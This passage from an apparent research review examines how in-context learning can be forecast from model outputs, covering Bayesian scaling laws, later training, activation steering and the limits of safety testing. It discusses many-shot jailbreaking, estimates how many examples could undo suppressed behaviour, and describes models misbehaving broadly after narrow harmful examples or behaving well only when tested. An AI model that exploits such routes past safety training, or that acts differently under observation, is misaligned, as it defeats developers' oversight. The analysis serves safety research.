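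In-context learning also faded in one-layer transformers trained on urns. These models never form induction heads, so nobody could have predicted the fading from an explanation based on competition with an induction circuit.

### What the forecasts take for granted

The theory doesn't cover the start of training, before the model resembles either predictor. With a constant learning rate, some models never fully memorized, which the formula doesn't allow. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but in regression the benefit depended on something as minor as the number of warm-up steps. In three of the classification configurations, the complexity measure failed, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

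A more basic limit is that the researchers already knew how the training tasks were generated, so they could write down both predictors, calculate their losses and compress their code. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on web text, because there is no agreed list of the tasks in the text and their distribution is unknown, which leaves the formula without predictors to average.

The forecasts also concern only the function that a model computes. As Gibson and colleagues found, a network could memorize or generalize with different circuits, and the formula would fit equally well. Which circuits it uses doesn't matter for predicting answers to prompts like those already tested. The algorithm should matter more when the prompts are of a new kind, when the model has been trained further or when someone edits its activations.

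### New kinds of prompt

The fits above used only sequences from the training tasks, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* leaves new tasks for later work. Park and colleagues' fitted weights did carry over to new tasks, which is some evidence that a description of outputs can do so.

Predictors that agreed in training can give different answers on more unusual prompts, and knowing the model's procedure then helps to predict its behaviour. For instance, von Oswald and colleagues could explain their sequence models' poor answers to regression prompts because they knew how the models paired the items. Internal evidence can also serve as a warning without fully explaining the behaviour, as the spectral signature did in Hill and colleagues' models.

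For language models, the claim that knowing the algorithm helps to predict behaviour still rests mostly on argument. Researchers can forecast how a model's answers change as a familiar kind of prompt gets longer, but they don't know the algorithm well enough to derive the model's answers to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a forecast from Bayes' rule. In its practical form, the model considers two possibilities: the task that the examples demonstrate, with prior probability $\rho^+$, and everything else, with prior $\rho^-$. These give a typical example the probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$. After $n$ examples, the expected probability of the next one is

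$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}},$$

where $K$ is a fitted number for how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose $P^+$ is 0.8, $P^-$ is 0.2, $K$ is 1 and the demonstrated task has a prior of 1%. The predicted probability starts at 21%, reaches 44% after three examples and 75% after five, and levels off at 80%.

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden Markov models, using Xie and colleagues' synthetic data. They fitted the Bayesian formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was about 5% of the average probability. A power law, which assumes no particular learning procedure, had an error of about 6%, and two other non-Bayesian curves had errors of 8% and 11%. The fitted priors for the five processes were also roughly equal, matching their equal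 shares of the training data.

The Bayesian formula had no such advantage on real language models. Arora and colleagues fitted all four curves to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and the average errors were all between 16% and 17%. They left out the last tenth of the context window, where many models got worse. They accept that the fits don't show that language models are Bayesian, since the other curves did equally well.

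Even a perfect learning curve describes only the behaviour that the examples demonstrate. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples from one narrow area can lead a language model to misbehave in other areas. A curve fitted to answers in the narrow area wouldn't reveal the misbehaviour elsewhere.

A Bayesian account suggests how it could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability for "misbehave in this area" and 0.1% for "misbehave everywhere". Both hypotheses make the examples equally likely, so the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1 however many examples the model sees. Once the examples have ruled out normal behaviour, the probability of "misbehave everywhere" has risen from 0.1% to 1/11, or about 9%. This account fits the finding, but others might too, and knowing the real procedure would help to predict how far the misbehaviour spreads. A tester could also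 find out by asking questions from other areas.

### Later training

The forecasts of fading show that researchers can sometimes use outputs alone to predict the effect of further training on the same data. It is harder to predict the effect of changing the training. Gibson and colleagues did this when they slowed the formation of the induction circuit and the diversity threshold moved as they expected. The formula with three fitted numbers has no term for how fast a circuit forms, so it would need refitting after such a change. Their result is good evidence that knowing the circuit can help, though only in small transformers.

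In practice, developers need to know what happens to unwanted behaviour after they train a language model against it. In many-shot jailbreaking, a user brings the behaviour back by filling a long prompt with examples of it. Arora and colleagues used their formula to ask whether later training removes what a model has learned about a task or only lowers the task's probability before the model sees any examples.

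Predicting whether more examples can undo the effect of later training requires knowing whether that training lowered the task's prior or removed the knowledge itself. In the example above, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the task by 4. If later training cuts the prior from 1% to 0.01%, a user needs about 3.3 more examples to undo the change. With weaker examples that each raise the odds by 10%, the user needs about 48, which fits easily in a long prompt. But if training removed the knowledge itself, by lowering $P^+$, more examples would not restore it.

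Arora and colleagues trained the small transformers further on data from just one of the five hidden Markov models, the favoured process. With enough data, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that process, and larger transformers needed more data before this happened. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more than the prior. It even made the favoured process's outputs less likely. All four curves fitted worse as this training went on, so the forecasts were least reliable where training had changed the model most.

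In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviours, but enough examples brought the behaviours back. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior and leaves the knowledge in place. They observed the behaviours return, but they inferred the division into prior and knowledge from a curve that fits no better than competing curves. To confirm this division, researchers would need to find something inside the model that acts like a prior and show that tuning changed little else.

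### Edits to the model

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and examples in the prompt as two ways to change the model's belief about what it should be doing.

In the simple example above, steering that multiplied the odds of a task by 16 would have the same effect as two demonstrations, so it would move the whole learning curve two examples to the left. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the learning curves were S-shaped, and steering shifted them. The researchers fitted their model to the curves at some steering strengths and used it to predict the curves at others. They also tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

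This does predict the effect of an edit, but it requires little knowledge of the algorithm. The researchers have to know that steering changes the same belief that the examples change, and they learn the rest from outputs. Most of the steering strengths they held out probably also lay between ones they had used for fitting.

The two formulas for language models also differ on long prompts. In Arora and colleagues' formula, every example counts equally. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the curve depends on $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is now the number of examples, so later examples count for less. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, going from 16 examples to 64 would double the evidence instead of quadrupling it. Both formulas could fit short prompts well and still give very different predictions for long ones.

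Predicting the effects of other edits requires knowing what happens inside the model. In the regression example, changing the stored sum of squares would affect a model that uses least squares but not one that takes a single gradient step, and past answers don't distinguish the two. Zhong and colleagues edited trained networks and found that their formulas for modular addition predicted the effects. The evidence for language models is weaker because Dai and colleagues' most effective patches changed a method's forecast rather than one of its intermediate steps.

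### Would more testing be enough?

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list in-context learning first among 18 open problems. They worry that a prompt can change what a model does after safety training is over. Without knowing how in-context learning works, developers can't easily predict whether a prompt will bypass safeguards or give the model a dangerous new ability. Engineers use the underlying physics as well as tests to certify bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and Anwar and colleagues think that language models may need a similar kind of understanding.

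Petrov and colleagues proved that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function if it gets the right prompt. If real language models had this property, no amount of safety training could rule out every harmful behaviour. But the proof uses weights set by hand and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

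Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, makes a more specific argument:

1. Learning in context works like temporary fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmful examples can undo a model's safety training.
3. So examples in a prompt should be able to undo it too, and longer context windows give attackers more room.
4. Developers can't remove this weakness without also removing much of what makes the models useful.

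The first step is the weakest, since it relies partly on the claim that language models run gradient descent on their prompts, and Deutch, Shen and their colleagues found little support for that. But the warning doesn't depend on gradient descent, and it may hold whichever algorithm is running. A Bayesian model that gives harmful behaviour a low but non-zero prior would be vulnerable in the same way, and so would any model that follows its examples closely enough.

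The argument also explains only some attacks, because many contain no examples. Some of these ask the model to play a character, and others exploit a conflict between its training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Millière hypothesises that such prompts trigger objectives inside the model.

One reply is that developers could simply test more, using long prompts, unrelated questions and deliberate attacks, and repeat the tests after every round of training. The record so far partly supports this. Testers had found many-shot jailbreaking before Arora and colleagues fitted curves to it, and the most accurate forecasts in this section were based on models' outputs.

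A model that passes a test on 10,000 random prompts without failing could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Millière makes the same point with an analogy to guessing passwords. Attackers also choose their prompts, and one who searches for weak spots should need far fewer attempts. Testers can search too, but finding no weak spots doesn't show that there are none.

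Testing also reveals least about a model that behaves well because it is being tested, which is the worst case Hubinger and colleagues described. Barez and colleagues argue that current behavioural safety measures are not robust to this kind of deception. They say it is unclear whether current methods for looking inside a model are good enough to deal with such failures, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Their survey lists the question of when safety requires knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms as an open problem.
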